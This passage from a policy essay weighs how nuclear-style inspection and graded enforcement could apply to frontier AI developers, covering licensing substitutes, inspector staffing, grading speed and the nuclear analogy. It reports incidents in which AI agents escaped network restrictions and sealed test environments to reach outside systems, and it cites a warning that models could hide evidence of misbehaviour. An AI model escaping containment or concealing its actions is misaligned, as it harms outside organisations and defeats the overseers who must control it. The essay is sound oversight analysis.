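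Later events suggest the first repairs did not go far enough. On September 20, an agent in another training run got past a network restriction and reached an outside service. OpenAI stopped the run, and by September 25 it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards. The pause went further than Column 4 requires. With a Red finding still open, a new event of the same kind would have forced the regulator to consider Column 5.

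Anthropic responded similarly after its Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop dangerous work quickly and stay in business, but weaker evidence that developers would do so without public attention or when a rival was about to release a better model.

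Responsibility is harder to assign when a third party runs the test. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet during Irregular's cyber evaluations, which were meant to be isolated. A nuclear licensee remains responsible for work it gives to contractors, and the same rule would suit a developer that hires a testing company. The rule fits less well when a government institute designs the test and switches off the developer's safeguards.

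### Limits without a license

US developers generally don't need a license to train a model, so a regulator would have no license to suspend or revoke and would need another basis for the responses in Columns 3 to 5.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests using access to advanced chips to enforce oversight. Only developers that accept oversight could accumulate the chips needed for frontier training. They would at first notify the government of large training runs and later need approval for them. Regulators could halt a run that broke the rules and might eventually decide which high-risk models can be released. Control over chips would give a regulator a means of enforcement as long as each new model needs more chips than the last, but it would do less against a developer that already owns enough. Belfield acknowledges that the case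 for the whole approach would weaken if better algorithms, or training across many sites, reduced the need for huge data centers.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) proposes an incentive based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits how much the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. A federal body would certify AI developers with good safety practices, and certified developers would have their liability capped. Developers might accept this more readily than a licensing requirement. But the cap would matter only to companies that expect large claims, and victims or taxpayers would bear the cost of any damage above it.

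Existing legal commitments could serve as a partial substitute. According to Not For Private Gain, state attorneys general obtained commitments on safety and security decisions when OpenAI restructured, and its nonprofit parent kept control over those decisions. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A court could order changes, as the NRC does in Column 5, but a lawsuit is slow and its outcome depends on what the state can prove. The suit also covers only one company, whereas the Action Matrix applies to every plant.

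### Few companies, many inspectors

The NRC employs 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations, according to the agency's *Benchmarking*, which compares its resident program with those of other agencies. Belfield estimates that frontier AI regulation could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff at each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Placing 15 people at each of eight AI developers, the low end of the Federal Reserve's range, would take 120 people, about as many as the NRC's resident program employs.

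Hiring these inspectors would be difficult. AMC Insights (2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying each of its 120 inspectors $1 million a year would cost a regulator $120 million annually. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average, so the industry could afford this through a levy. If the levy went to the regulator, developers would also no longer pay their own evaluators. Qualified people would still be scarce for some time, because new inspectors would need long training, as the NRC's risk analysts do.

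High pay would not remove the risk that inspectors become too close to a company where they might later work. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one site, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Reuters reports that the developers considered barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it could make oversight worse. The NRC's regional inspectors learn a lot by seeing how different plants handle the same problem, and a public inspector bound by law to keep secrets could safely visit every developer.

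A small industry also makes it harder to set thresholds. The NRC could see what was unusual among roughly a hundred reactors. With eight developers, one bad company is more than 12% of the industry, so a regulator could not tell an unusual result from a normal one and would have to rely on written rules from the start. RAND studied seven US security compliance regimes, including the nuclear industry's, and warned that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms. Limiting the scheme to developers with models at the High level would avoid most of that problem.

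### Grading at the speed of AI development

The NRC's 255-day target for deciding a finding's final color is far too slow for AI. Counting from July 20, 2026, the final color of the Hugging Face finding would be due on April 1, 2027, almost seven months after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

The regulator could separate the immediate response from the final color. Inspectors could stop the affected activity within a day based on the facts they have, and a panel could issue a provisional color within two weeks. The NRC spends much of its review time on risk models that this scheme does not use. In the Hugging Face case, the color depended on which systems the agents reached and who noticed first, and both were known within ten days. A wrong provisional color could be expensive for a developer, so the hold on the activity should expire unless the regulator confirms it by a fixed date.

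Rapid change also makes the rules outdated. A test environment that safely contains one model may not contain the next, and a baseline inspection from the spring may describe safeguards that no longer exist by the autumn. This is a good argument for Leicht's focus on the company, because how a developer approves changes, investigates failures and treats staff who object will usually change more slowly than its models.

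### Short records and hidden failures

An AI regulator would lack the NRC's long record of inspections, so its first colors would be partly guesses. Like the NRC in 1999, it could run a trial before attaching any limits to the colors. If California's count is roughly right, there are already dozens of incidents to practice on. Two teams could grade them separately and compare results. This would show whether the rules are clear, but not whether the colors match the danger.

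The more serious problem is that under a graded response, regulators act only after something goes wrong. That suits reactors, where precursors are far more common than core damage. The Hugging Face attack suggests that there can be warnings with AI too, since the agents did real but limited harm that outsiders could see. With a more capable model, there might be no such warning. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of misbehavior and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical. Kierans and colleagues raise a related concern about models that developers use internally for long periods before release, when outside regulators cannot see them.

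Resident inspectors could help oversee internal use, because they would be on site before a model is released. They could also keep copies of records where the models cannot alter them. Neither measure addresses a first failure that is already catastrophic. For that, a regulator would have to set limits before any lapse occurs, for example by requiring approval for the largest training runs. The NRC also relies on both advance limits and inspection. It reviews a reactor's design and sets license conditions before the plant runs, then checks performance through the Reactor Oversight Process.

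### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is software anyone can copy, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its dangers far more than they did about the atomic bomb. AMC Insights adds that inspectors looking for sarin only have to check whether it is present, because it has no civilian use. The same chips can train a medical model and a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

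Most of these points count more against treaties modeled on nuclear arms control, where inspectors search for something a state may be hiding, than against inspecting a known company at a known address. Power plant inspectors also judge whether a useful technology is being operated safely. Kierans and colleagues defend the comparison on similar grounds. They compare a disaster caused by an AI system that escapes control with a reactor meltdown rather than with nuclear weapons. They accept that the likelihood and sources of an AI disaster are less clear.

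Hatz argues that comparing nuclear policy with AI policy is useful despite the differences between the two fields, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Nuclear history can also widen the range of policies that people take seriously. These are fair reasons to study the NRC but weak reasons to copy it, because a historical comparison can only suggest a design for oversight, and it would take a trial to show whether inspectors and developers could use it.

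A developer overseen through a table of rules could also learn to keep every finding Green while overlooking uncomfortable facts. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, which found that the system of oversight encouraged "automated decision making" and let people overlook such facts while they followed formal procedures.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Bank examiners have more freedom than NRC inspectors to decide what to investigate and how hard to press, which suits a field without an agreed measure of risk. But that freedom makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an examiner has been too lenient. Bank supervisors also concentrated on individual firms before the 2008 crisis and neglected the risks that arose between them. An AI regulator could give its inspectors similar freedom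 to investigate and still publish the rules for turning their findings into limits on a developer.
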